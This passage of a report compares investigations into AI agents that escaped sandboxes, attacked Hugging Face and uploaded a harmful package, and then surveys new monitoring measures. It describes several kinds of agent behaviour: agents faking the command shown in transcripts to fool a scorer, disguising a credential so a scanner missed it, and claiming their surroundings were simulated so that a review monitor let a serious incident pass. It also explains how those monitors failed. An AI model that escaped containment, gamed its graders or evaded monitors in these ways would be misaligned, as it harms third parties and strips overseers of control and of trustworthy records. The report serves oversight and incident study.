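| Main evidence | Agents' logs from a code sandbox, matched with the platform's own logs | Server logs, transcripts and files that agents had stored outside | Transcripts and the main message board |
| Period | 9–13 July | 20 April–20 July | Mainly 7–13 July |
| What it shows best | What the agents did on the platform | How the agents got out and which systems they reached | How the agents worked together and what reasons they wrote down |
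| Main limitation | The first analysis couldn't identify the agents' operator | The company is judging its own conduct | OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public details |

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face says the attack was spread over short-lived sandboxes, so it could reconstruct the attack only because some of the agents' logs had survived. Hugging Face also needed an AI model that would read the logs. Elastic, a software company with a security business, reports that hosted AI services blocked the evidence because it looked like an attack, so Hugging Face did the analysis itself. Similar filters also blocked METR until OpenAI switched them off for the investigation.

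METR and OpenAI agree that an internal research model carried out most of the attack, but they disagree about why. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their test tasks. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many of the tasks were impossible and the agents had already found another way to produce the answers. METR's evidence is more detailed, but it comes largely from the agents' own reasoning text.

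The two reports also seem to disagree about tampering. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its set, in which agents had made the record show one command while the machine ran another. The agents' reasoning text suggests they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

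Both statements can be true, because an intact log can still contain a false output, as in the earlier experiment with the altered software test. The examples METR found were small and easy to spot, and the transcripts included the steps agents took to set up the deception. A more careful deception would be harder to find without a separate record of processes.

### What the disclosed cases leave out

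Detecting these incidents generally took longer than disclosing them. OpenAI learned of its agents' role nine days after the break-in began and told the public a day later. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents, and at most a week to announce them. Measuring only the total time from incident to announcement would make slow detection look like secrecy. It is less clear how quickly Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident, which it found in August or later and announced after 31 August.

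The true delays across the industry are probably longer than those in the table, which can't include incidents that nobody has noticed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents at major AI companies. Some discoveries also depended on others. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, and found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. If Hugging Face had said nothing, the rest might have come out much later or not at all.

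In the cases with the longest delays, the records existed, but nobody had read or acted on them. That finding may not apply to ordinary companies. OpenAI and Anthropic keep full transcripts, including the models' reasoning text, whereas a company that uses OpenTelemetry's defaults doesn't record prompts or outputs. If one of its agents caused a similar incident, the company might have nothing to search three months later.

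### What the companies changed

The companies have mostly changed how they read and respond to records. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning text, but had used it mainly on internal coding work. It has extended this monitoring to training and tests of its frontier models, and aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. It is also adding sensors on host machines, a common standard for monitoring networks and accounts, and automated checks that the alarms work.

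OpenAI's new rules for how staff respond to alerts may matter more than the changes to its monitoring. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. On 27 June, the staff on call had no such rule and let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but people had already received two alerts by then, so a third would have helped only if it had led them to stop the tests.

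The long-running model led OpenAI to judge whole sequences of actions. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognized it. Each step could look acceptable on its own. The new monitor follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

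Anthropic has added software that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended its later review of transcripts to most other internal use of agents. Outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards are expected to monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. METR will investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents under an initial eight-week agreement that gives it access to transcripts from outside the periods in question.

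Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The blocking software reliably caught the behaviour. The software that reviews transcripts afterwards caught two incidents but missed the most serious, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and this monitor treated the claim as true. A record of the connections to those systems would have been harder to dismiss as part of a simulation.
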